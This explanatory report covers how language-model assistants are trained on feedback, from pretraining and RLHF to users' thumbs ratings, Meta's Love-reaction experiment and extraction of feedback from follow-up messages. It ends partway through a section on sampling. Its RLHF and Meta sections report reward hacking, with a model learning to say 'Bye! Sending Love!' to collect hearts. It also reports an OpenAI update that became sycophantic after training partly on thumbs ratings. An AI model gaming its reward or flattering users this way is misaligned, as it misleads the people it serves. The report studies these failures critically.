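# What language-model assistants can learn from their users: the sources, frequency and reliability of feedback

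## How an assistant learns, and where users' feedback enters

A language-model assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run the model on data, compare its output with a target or give it a score, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the next output. Feedback, in the widest sense, is whatever supplies that target or score.

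ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media. The assistant mostly does not learn directly from each of them as they talk. Few users say outright whether an answer was good, and much of the feedback in training comes from people and programs that took no part in the conversation.

### One exchange about a chart

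Suppose a user uploads a table of monthly sales and asks for a chart. The assistant writes a short script, runs it and shows the picture. A minute later the user writes "label the y-axis". The assistant redraws the chart with a label, and the user downloads it. This exchange could leave behind:

- a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on either answer, perhaps with a written comment
- a choice between two charts, if the interface happened to show two side by side
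- the message "label the y-axis" itself
- whatever the user writes after the second chart: thanks, another correction, a new request
- a click on the button that generates the answer again
- the download, or a copy of the script
- changes the user makes to the chart by hand, if that happens where the developer can see it
- the time between an answer and the next message
- the end of the conversation, and whether the user comes back next week with another table
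- the result of running the script, which may be a picture or an error message

The thumbs and the choice between two charts are *explicit feedback*, a judgement the user gives on purpose through a control made for it. *Implicit feedback* is a judgement inferred from what the user writes or does for other reasons. The user downloads the chart for a slide, and the developer may take the download as a sign of approval.

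Feedback can also be either an *observation*, which shows what happened after an action, or an *evaluation*, which is a judgement of how good the action was. The error message and the download are observations. A thumbs-down is an evaluation, but it doesn't show whether the colours, the missing label or the slow reply annoyed the user. "Label the y-axis" falls between the two. The user states quite exactly what they want next, and the request suggests that the first chart had no label. It is less clear whether the first chart was bad, since people who build something in steps often ask for the next detail without complaining about the last.

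Four properties determine how much a developer can learn from such signals. *Density* is the number of usable signals per unit of behaviour, and it depends on the unit chosen. One follow-up message per answer is only one signal per 300 tokens if the answer is 300 tokens long. *Delay* is the time between the behaviour and the signal, here about a second for the error message, a minute for the correction and a week for the return visit. *Noise* is variation in the signal that is unrelated to the quality of the answer, as when a finger slips or two careful judges disagree. *Selection* concerns which users give feedback, and on which answers. If only irritated users press the thumbs buttons, the ratings leave out what other users think.

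### The training stages, and who supplies the feedback

Training starts with next-token pretraining. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates it with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training the model's predictions are largely random. Each adjustment of the weights then raises the probability of the word that really came next in the text. In symbols, the loss at each position is

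$$-\log \pi(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}),$$

where $\pi$ is the *policy*, the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is zero if the model gave the real next token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

In pretraining, the feedback comes from text that people wrote for their own purposes. It is extremely dense, with one target for every token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the complete recipe for a family of open models, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-weight model, pretraining and two shorter continuations of it took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, while all the later stages together took about nine days. A model that has only been pretrained can write plotting scripts, because its data contain many of them. But it may also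 continue a request for a chart with another request for a chart, as a forum page would.

Training on example answers, or supervised fine-tuning, deals with that. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for finding out which texts a model trained on, describes this stage as applying the same next-token loss to prompt-response pairs. At OpenAI, the responses come from humans or existing models, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), for which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built a set of some 13,000 prompts with written answers. Customers had typed some of the prompts into a trial interface and contractors wrote the rest, but only the contractors decided what a good answer looked like. A cap of 200 prompts per customer kept the heaviest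 users from dominating the data.

The next stage in that work was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has three parts.

1. **Paid comparisons.** The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
2. **A reward model.** Ouyang and colleagues trained a second model to give any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts the contractors' choices. For a pair in which they preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that about 73% of judgements favour the higher-scoring answer.
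3. **A policy update.** The assistant then wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human label. The reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more probable.

The quantity that the policy update maximises, leaving aside an optional term for pretraining text, is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model after training on the example answers, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the policy can learn to produce answers that raise the measured reward but are no better, a problem called *reward hacking*.

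The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the feedback is far less detailed than in pretraining. The reward model gives one score to a whole answer, so if the chart without a label scores badly, the score doesn't show that the missing label was the reason. Working out which parts of an answer caused the result is the problem of *credit assignment*.

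The comparisons are also noisy. Any two contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so on more than a quarter of the pairs at least one of them must have been wrong. The contractors were also judging responses to other people's prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler who only reads a prompt may misjudge what its writer intended. In the chart example, the contractor has to guess whether the label matters, while the user knows.

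Some developers leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* summarises it, adjusts the assistant directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. A person or an automated system still has to choose between the answers in each pair.

Paid judges are still part of the process in 2026. Cox reports from leaked documents that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that they check whether a reply addresses the question and whether its tone is patronising or sycophantic (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). They do not grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes, and one reviewer said the guidelines change and often contradict themselves. Google's *Gemini Apps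 Privacy Notice* says that its reviewers also suggest better responses, so they provide example answers as well as judgments.

Users' ratings can also enter at this stage. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update of GPT-4o partly on a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI thinks this signal was probably one of several causes. OpenAI also tests candidate models on a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. This feedback helps OpenAI decide which model to release but does not change the model's weights.

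In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program replaces the judge. It follows a fixed rule, comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests, and returns a pass or a fail. This feedback arrives quickly and in any volume the developer has the computing power for, but a model learns little from tasks it always passes. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, reports that the model's developers discarded prompts it already solved too often. A test could establish that the chart script runs and that the y-axis has a label, but it would have trouble establishing that the label is what the user's audience needs.

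Developers can choose the order of the stages. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares open models before and after these later stages, lists OLMo 2 as going from example answers to DPO to checkable tasks, and Apertus 1.5 as having reinforcement learning before DPO. A variant of Olmo 3 skipped the example answers.

### What changes during a conversation, and what changes later

When the user writes "label the y-axis", the message becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next tokens, and a labelled chart appears without any training. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe one interaction as a triple $(x, y, o)$: the conversation so far, the assistant's answer, and the user's next message. The assistant produced the first chart from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ and produces the second from $\pi_\theta(\cdot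 \mid x, y, o)$, with the same weights $\theta$. Models often adapt well in this way, and Kleine Buening and colleagues note that a model can frequently infer from an error report which part of its code was wrong.

The improvement lasts only as long as the message stays in the model's context. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the model does not retain it afterwards, so a new conversation may well begin with another bare axis. Some products reduce this problem with a memory feature, which saves notes about a user and adds them to later prompts. The model is still adapting through text, and the notes help only the user they describe.

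*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares supplying a fact in the prompt with training it into the weights. In one condition, the original model receives a fact in its prompt together with a question. In the other, the experimenters train the model on twenty facts in sequence and then ask the question without the fact, so any knowledge of it has to come from the weights. Each update changes weights that previous updates have already altered, and the experiment tests whether the earlier facts remain usable.

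*In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives one practical reason not to update the weights after every message. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, these records no longer describe the model in use.

The usual alternative is to store conversations and use some of them to train a later version. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between May 2024 and May 2025, so months could easily have passed before a user's correction had any chance of affecting the weights. By then, the model in training may differ from the one that gave the answer. For example, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained newer models on public logs of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. These logs were not *on-policy*, which means produced by the same version of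 the model that is being trained.

Later training also requires deciding how broadly a piece of feedback applies, a question that never comes up inside the conversation. "Label the y-axis" might mean that this chart needs a label, that this user likes labels, or that every chart should have one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* treats this as the central difficulty, because a single message can support several changes, each for different circumstances, or no lasting change at all.

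### Which conversations developers may train on

All of this depends on the developer being allowed to use the conversation. For personal accounts it usually is, unless the user objects. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that conversations from individual users may train its models unless they opt out. Google's terms allow the same while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Anthropic made the change later, when its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether to allow training. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, from September 2026, lists Claude, Grok and Microsoft's Copilot among the services that train on consumer chats unless the user opts out. It found no way for users of Meta AI in the United States to refuse.

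Opting out mainly affects future training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that a user's data stay in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way. Temporary or "incognito" chats in ChatGPT and Claude also stay out of general training, according to Business Today's *Can people at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft read your AI chats?*

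Rating an answer can override a user's decision to opt out of training. OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation around the rating. Google collects the feedback together with the last 24 hours of the user's chats. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Among users who have opted out, then, the conversations available for training are a highly selected sample, largely those in which someone felt strongly enough to rate an answer.

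Business accounts have the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on conversations from its business products or its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's article for commercial customers gives the same default, with an exception for feedback that someone explicitly submits. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can also switch off the rating buttons. Google says only that work and school accounts may fall under different terms. If the user with the sales table works from a company account, the request for a label will most likely improve that one chart and never reach a training set.

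## Ratings, reactions and choices between answers

The simplest way to find out whether an answer was good is to ask the user who received it. Assistants do this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, emoji and comment boxes, and sometimes by showing a second answer to compare with the first. These methods differ in how much users can express and in how many users respond.

### What each control records

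| Control | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One judgement, good or bad, of one answer | The reason, and how good or bad the answer was |
| Comment box or list of reasons | What the user thinks went right or wrong | Anything the user can't name or doesn't want to type |
| Emoji reaction, such as a heart | A feeling about one answer | Whether the content or the tone caused it |
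| "Better", "same" or "worse" after regenerating | A comparison between the new answer and the old one | Users who were content with the old one and never regenerated |
| Choice between two answers side by side | Which answer to the same request the user prefers | By how much, and whether either answer is any good |

If the user with the sales table pressed thumbs-down on the unlabelled chart, a comment such as "no axis label" would explain the rating. But writing the comment takes about as long as asking the assistant for the label, and only asking gets the user a better chart.

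*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documented ChatGPT's feedback controls as of May 2023. Clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down opened a text box with checkboxes that reflected the idea that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. By May 2024, ChatGPT offered a list of categories after a thumbs-down and sometimes had users choose between two answers. Categories are quicker to select and easier to count than free text, but users with an unusual complaint may just pick the nearest one. Users also could not change a rating once they had sent it, even if they later discovered that a plausible answer they had given a thumbs-up was wrong.

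A rating can also cover more than one answer. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* describes a 2024 browser plugin that lets people donate their conversations with language models to a public collection. They can rate a whole conversation afterwards or, on one chat site, each answer as it arrives. Rating each answer as it arrives gives more detailed data, because a developer can't tell from a single thumbs-up on a conversation with six answers which of them the user liked. It also saves users from rereading the conversation.

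### Who presses the buttons, and why

Cooper and Zafiroglu also surveyed 526 people who had used ChatGPT. The survey is now dated, since only about 15% of American adults had tried ChatGPT at the time. They recruited respondents from social media, developer forums and the paid-survey site Prolific, where a screening questionnaire had asked about chatbot use and feedback. The sample therefore leans towards people who give feedback, and Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that it doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general or those who rate answers. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had already used AI or data-science tools in some depth.

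In this group, 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once, 63% had rated a regenerated answer and 29% had written a comment. Daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments, though neither association was strong. Among the 152 people who had written comments, the most common motive was to contribute to AI development, well ahead of describing their own use of the product, reporting bugs and suggesting features. Social or ethical concerns came last of the listed motives. The commenters are mostly volunteers who want to help improve a product, so we may learn little from their comments about what bothers other users.

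Another 78 respondents had given no feedback through the interface. Of these, 27 did not know that they could and 7 were unsure how. A further 21 lacked the time or interest, and 17 were satisfied and saw no need. Only one person was dissatisfied and thought that feedback would not lead to improvements. The first two groups, more than four in ten of these people, were silent for reasons unrelated to the answers, so it would be a mistake to treat silence as approval or mild disapproval.

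How often people rate answers is harder to learn from a survey. Among the 400 respondents who had used the thumbs, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports far fewer ratings in the usage logs of Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs on every answer. Users rated about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total. These ratings were spread over about 120 conversations, or 2% of all conversations. The product and its users differ from those in the survey, and one "time" using ChatGPT may contain many turns. Even so, the gap is too wide for the survey figures to serve as an estimate of the share of answers that ordinary users rate.

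### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to react with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a model to get more hearts and then tested it on real users. A heart is explicit feedback, like a thumbs-up, although they call it an implicit signal.

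They chose the heart because it is clearly positive, common enough in absolute numbers and linked to *retention*, meaning that a new user is still active 8 to 14 days after the first day. They estimated that link with a regression that controlled for, among other things, how many prompts the user sent on the first day. When the share of first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher. For the same increase in the share with a thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

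This relationship is modest. For a user with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 52%, and an increase of 10 percentage points is enormous for a reaction that one message in a thousand receives. The regression also doesn't show that better answers caused both the hearts and the return visits. People who enjoy chatting with a machine may give more hearts and come back more often regardless of the answers' quality.

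#### Predicting a heart

Meta then built a reward model from a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest request, the answer, and a label $s$ that was 1 if the answer had received a heart and 0 if it had not. At the natural rate, a million examples would include only about 1,000 hearts, so Meta raised their share to 10%, or 100,000. The reward model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, learned to output a probability $p$ of a heart by minimising

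$$-s \log p - (1-s)\log(1-p).$$

Han and colleagues call this prediction P[Love].

The label 0 is a problem because it covers both bad answers and good answers that nobody happened to react to. Reactions are so rare that the lack of one is almost no evidence about an answer's quality. Users also seldom reward a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such cases with a safety classifier, but this helped only slightly. They left the data largely unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

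The model predicted hearts well. In conversations later than its training data, it ranked an answer that received a heart above one that did not about 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also ran the same 10,000 prompts through ten versions of Meta's chatbot that the company had already tested on users and had not optimised for hearts. They compared each version's average P[Love] score with the change in hearts during its live test and found a correlation of 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but a correlation that strong lets a developer spot a version that will get fewer hearts before any user sees it.

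However, the correlation concerns hearts, which reflect a narrow part of quality. The high-scoring answers were often farewells or emotional or empathetic messages, and the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues say that using the reward model alone would overweight positive tone. They also found signals such as retention much harder to predict from the answers, even though retention was part of the reason for choosing hearts.

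#### Training for hearts

For the main experiment, Meta trained three variants of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that a reward model ranked best, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Helpfulness, safety and Love each had their own reward model and prompts. The helpfulness reward came from paid annotators' choices between pairs of answers. All three variants gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight on Love.

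| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions in live tests | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta randomly assigned users to the variants, with at least a million prompts in each group. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,097 with one variant and 1,280 with another. The larger gain is far greater than chance would produce. The smaller one is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. This calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and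 the 9.7% increase might not remain statistically significant in a stricter analysis.

The aggressive variant's helpfulness score fell by 16%, but the scores have no natural zero, so the difference between two scores is more informative than the percentage change. Under the formula for paired comparisons, the aggressive variant's gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, and the moderate variant's gap of 0.07 implies about 52%. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both variants, while wrongful refusals fell slightly. Han and colleagues nevertheless describe the gain of up to 28% as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is too generous to the aggressive variant.

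Training on users' hearts mostly changed the model's tone. Answers became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model also learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart as they close a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. The aggressive variant overused phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and when a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said farewell after each message. Both variants trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

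This is reward hacking. Farewells had accompanied user satisfaction, but saying goodbye earlier does not make users more satisfied. Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes in the moderate variant and recommend trying several weights to limit the effect. For future work, they propose rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which should permit "bye" at the end of a conversation and discourage it elsewhere.

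The paper appeared in July 2025, a few months after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update trained partly on thumbs ratings. Meta's experiment is smaller in scope but easier to interpret, because its three variants differed only in the weight given to hearts.

### How selection distorts a score

Even if every click were sincere, the score would depend on who clicks. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people receive an answer and 90% of them are satisfied. If 1% of the 9,000 satisfied users press thumbs-up and 3% of the 1,000 dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the developer sees 90 positive clicks and 30 negative ones, so 75% of the clicks are positive.

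In general, if a share $q$ of users is satisfied, satisfied users click with probability $a$ and dissatisfied users with probability $b$, then

$$\text{positive share of clicks} = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}.$$

To calculate $q$, the developer needs to know the ratio of $b$ to $a$, which can't be calculated from the clicks. With a hundred times as many users, the developer would still get the same misleading 75%, only more precisely.

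Comparisons over time are safer, as long as users' clicking habits stay the same. If satisfaction in the example drops to 80%, the clicks become 80 positive and 60 negative, and the score falls to 57%, which exaggerates the drop but gets its direction right. But suppose satisfaction stays at 90% and a new design makes the thumbs-down button easier to find, so that 5% of dissatisfied users press it. The score then falls to 64%, although nobody is less satisfied.

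In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations with Claude that users had submitted to Anthropic with feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They searched for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The share of moderate or severe cases appeared to rise over the period. The model's behaviour or the mix of people giving feedback may have changed, and Sharma and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause.

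Randomly assigning users to two versions, as Meta did, makes the groups alike at the start. But a version can change how willing people are to click. A chatbot that says "Sending Love!" may prompt users to click a love reaction in return, even if its answers are no better.

### Side-by-side choices

A choice between two answers removes part of this problem. If a rating were the sum of the answer's quality, how easy the request was to satisfy, and how generous the user is, the last two would cancel out when the same user compared two answers to the same request. A strict judge and a lenient one can then agree on which chart is better, even if the strict judge would give both a thumbs-down. However, a choice doesn't show whether the better chart is good enough to use.

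Han and colleagues measured how much this advantage matters for a reward model. They took a public set of paired preferences on helpfulness and kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair, labelled good or bad. This imitates thumbs data, where every rating belongs to a different conversation. A reward model trained on these single ratings was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on whole pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 samples. A model can therefore learn to rank answers from thumbs, if there are enough of them. But the experiment used a label for every answer it kept, whereas real users choose which answers to rate and leave others unrated.

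Developers can collect side-by-side choices from their own users, from paid annotators or from the public. On a public voting site such as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. Unlike paid annotators, these voters judge answers to their own requests. But they select themselves, and some are probably there to test models and don't need the answer. Paid annotators work through the pairs they receive, including dull ones that volunteers would skip. They also follow guidelines, which make their judgements more uniform and base them on the developer's idea of a good answer.

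Forcing users to choose between two answers can record preferences they barely have. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight annotators each compared 12 pairs of conversations and could mark the answers as equally good. They did so in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, their preference matched an automated correctness score 41 times (72%). Without the option to mark a tie, those 39 comparisons would also have been recorded as preferences, many of them close to random.

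### How far judges agree

When two people compare the same answers, how often they agree shows how much the label depends on who gave it. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed about 73% of the time in 2022. Researchers still use a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues as a reference point. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional support by language models, reports that the study found about 63% agreement when judges could declare a tie and 81% on pairs where neither judge did.

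More recent agreement rates vary widely with the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators deciding whether an answer broke a particular written rule agreed 88.9% of the time.

Raw percentages can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, so researchers often report a version that corrects for chance:

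$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The yes-or-no question in *EUDAIMONIA* has a $\kappa$ of 0.76. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters compared 400 pairs of replies from dementia-care dialogues and reached 0.52, which the paper attributes to the task's subjectivity.

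*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people score 300 answers, and any two people's scores correlated at 0.967 on average. Scores can correlate this strongly even when people disagree about which of two good answers is better, because if some answers are hopeless and others excellent, everyone can put the whole set in nearly the same order. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had seven raters judge 23 pairs of answers, 21 of them chosen because language models had disagreed about which was better. Agreement ranged from 100% on some pairs to 40% on others, which is about what an even split among the raters produces. These pairs were deliberately hard, so the range doesn't show how common such splits are.

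The right response to disagreement between judges depends on its cause. Suppose every pair has one right answer and each judge finds it with probability $c$, independently of the others. Two judges then agree with probability $c^2 + (1-c)^2$, so agreement of 73% implies that each is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three such judges would be right about 93% of the time, so paying for more judgements would be sensible. But if one group of people likes short answers and another likes long ones, extra judges only establish which group is larger. A model trained on the majority's choice would then serve the minority worse, even though the combined labels would look more consistent.

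This calculation is rarely possible for an ordinary thumbs rating, because usually only one person had the conversation. A developer can ask contractors to rate the same answer and compare their ratings with the user's, but a disagreement would not show which rating was wrong.

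## What users write next: corrections, rephrasings and thanks

Most users never press a rating button, but many write another message, such as a request to label the y-axis of a sales chart. The developer then has to work out whether the message was a complaint, a compliment or simply the next request.

### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback in users' follow-up messages into five kinds. One author read the first 300 conversations with at least one follow-up message in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. Removing those that were offensive or not in English left 223, of which 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in total.

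| Kind | Example after the first chart | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Make a chart of monthly sales with labels on both axes" | 37 |
| Correction with the fix | "No, the y-axis should say 'sales in euros'" | 18 |
| Correction without the fix | "That chart is wrong" | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Which year is this?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

A correction that includes the fix describes a better answer, while "that chart is wrong" only marks the answer as bad. A request for clarification suggests that the answer was on the right track but left something out. Praise is easy to spot from words such as "thanks" or "great". A rephrasing has no such words, because the user writes as if starting the conversation again, so a reader can recognise it only by comparing it with the earlier request.

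A second annotator reread the first 100 conversations, 68 of which passed the filter. The two annotators agreed fairly well on where there was feedback ($\kappa$ = 0.65). Where both saw feedback, they chose the same kind 79% of the time.

### Messages that are hard to classify

"Label the y-axis" is hard to classify. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses almost the same message as its first example of implicit feedback, because it implies that the first chart didn't fully satisfy the user. The message would probably not count as pushback under the rules in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents (assistants that edit and run code themselves). Pushback there includes rejecting the agent's work, interrupting the agent, changing its approach or asking a question that doubts one of its choices. It excludes giving the next step after the agent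 has finished and adding information that the agent could not have had.

Some messages are hard to classify because the user may or may not still be talking about the previous answer. In one LMSYS conversation, a user asked how the model worked, received a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Don-Yehiya and colleagues' software labelled this a request for clarification, while their human annotator considered it a new request. The researchers concede that the question could mean the description left something out.

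In other cases the message is clearly about the answer, but the answer wasn't wrong. A later paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The message has the form of a correction with the fix, yet most people who ask for a pasta recipe would be happy with the first one. The researchers had a language model decide which negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Only 47.9% of it qualified, which suggests that about half of the negative feedback concerns what one particular person wanted. A human annotator checked 165 of the model's verdicts and marked 86% as correct.

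A message can also do two things at once. Liu and colleagues cite "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which praises the answer and asks for the missing part. Such mixtures were rare in their data, appearing in 5 of 443 messages.

Feedback is often easier to recognise when the user can see the result of the assistant's work. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, describes one in which the agent reports a successful repair and the user replies with a screenshot of the feature still failing. In another, the user reverts the agent's work and asks for a completely different approach.

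### What automatic extraction loses

Reading a million conversations by hand is impractical, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, descriptions of the five kinds. They asked it to copy out each passage of feedback and name its kind. Much of the material drops out along the way:

1. The collection starts with one million conversations.
2. Only 334,319 of them are long enough to contain a follow-up message.
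3. The model extracted 173,859 cases of feedback from 115,312 of these conversations.
4. If the model was as accurate as in a test against the human labels, about 75,000 of these cases are genuine.
5. The model also named the right kind for about 49,000.

In that test, the model extracted 134 passages from the hand-labelled conversations, and 58 of them matched one of the 101 human-labelled cases:

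$$\text{precision} = \frac{58}{134} \approx 0.43, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{58}{101} \approx 0.57.$$

Precision is the share of extracted cases that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the model finds. The paper estimates recall at 0.58 by repeatedly resampling the test data. At that rate, the full collection would contain about 130,000 real cases, and the model would have missed about 55,000.

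These projections are rough. The test covered only English conversations, and its matching rule was strict. An extracted passage had to lie inside the one the human had marked and be at least half as long, so a passage that began a few words too early counted as an error. But some errors were real and systematic. The model never used the label "correction without the fix", although the human had found 13 such cases. It never confused praise with a negative kind of feedback, so its labels are more reliable for telling positive from negative feedback than for identifying the exact kind.

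The model found feedback in 34.5% of the usable conversations. The human count was the same share, 77 of 223, though the paper describes it as about 30%. The match is partly luck, because the model made 76 false extractions and missed 43 genuine cases in the test.

The extracted data had about 15 negative cases for each positive one. The human count had about 10, though nine cases of praise are too few for a precise ratio. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't find the imbalance surprising, because users can get a better answer by correcting the assistant but usually not by thanking it.

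The instructions made a large difference. When they left out the five kinds and called for any text that showed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693 passages, and none matched the human labels. It often picked the user's opening request, which came before any answer. Asking the model to rate its confidence didn't help either, because it gave the highest score to more than 96% of its findings.

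Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every follow-up message in a conversation, using a newer prompt with worked examples. It found more feedback than the older prompt (recall was 36%, up from 27%) but also raised more false alarms (precision was 61%, down from 76%). With this many errors, an automatic count is weak evidence of how common feedback is. The data can still be useful, though, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues improved models by training on extracted praise.

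### Why the published rates disagree

Published estimates of how often users give feedback seem to vary widely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in about a third of conversations, while Liu and colleagues write that it makes up more than half of user messages at later turns. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages as 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

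| | Material | Unit | Who judged | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 223 LMSYS conversations with a follow-up | Conversation | One of the researchers | 35% |
| Liu and colleagues | 74 LMSYS conversations already known to contain feedback, and 34 from WildChat | Follow-up message | The researchers | More than half at later turns |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 exchanges from WildChat | Follow-up message | A language model | 18% |

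WildChat is a public collection of conversations between OpenAI's GPT models and users who got free access in return for sharing their logs. According to Liu and colleagues, it reflects everyday needs better than LMSYS, which many people used to test models.

#### Units

Part of the disagreement disappears once the units match. If each follow-up message contains feedback with probability $p$, independently of the others, a conversation with $k$ follow-ups contains at least one case with probability

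$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ = 0.18, the chance of at least one such message is 18% with one follow-up, 33% with two and 63% with five. Users could therefore be behaving in much the same way in both datasets, even though the figure is 18% for WildChat messages and 35% for LMSYS conversations.

#### Sampling

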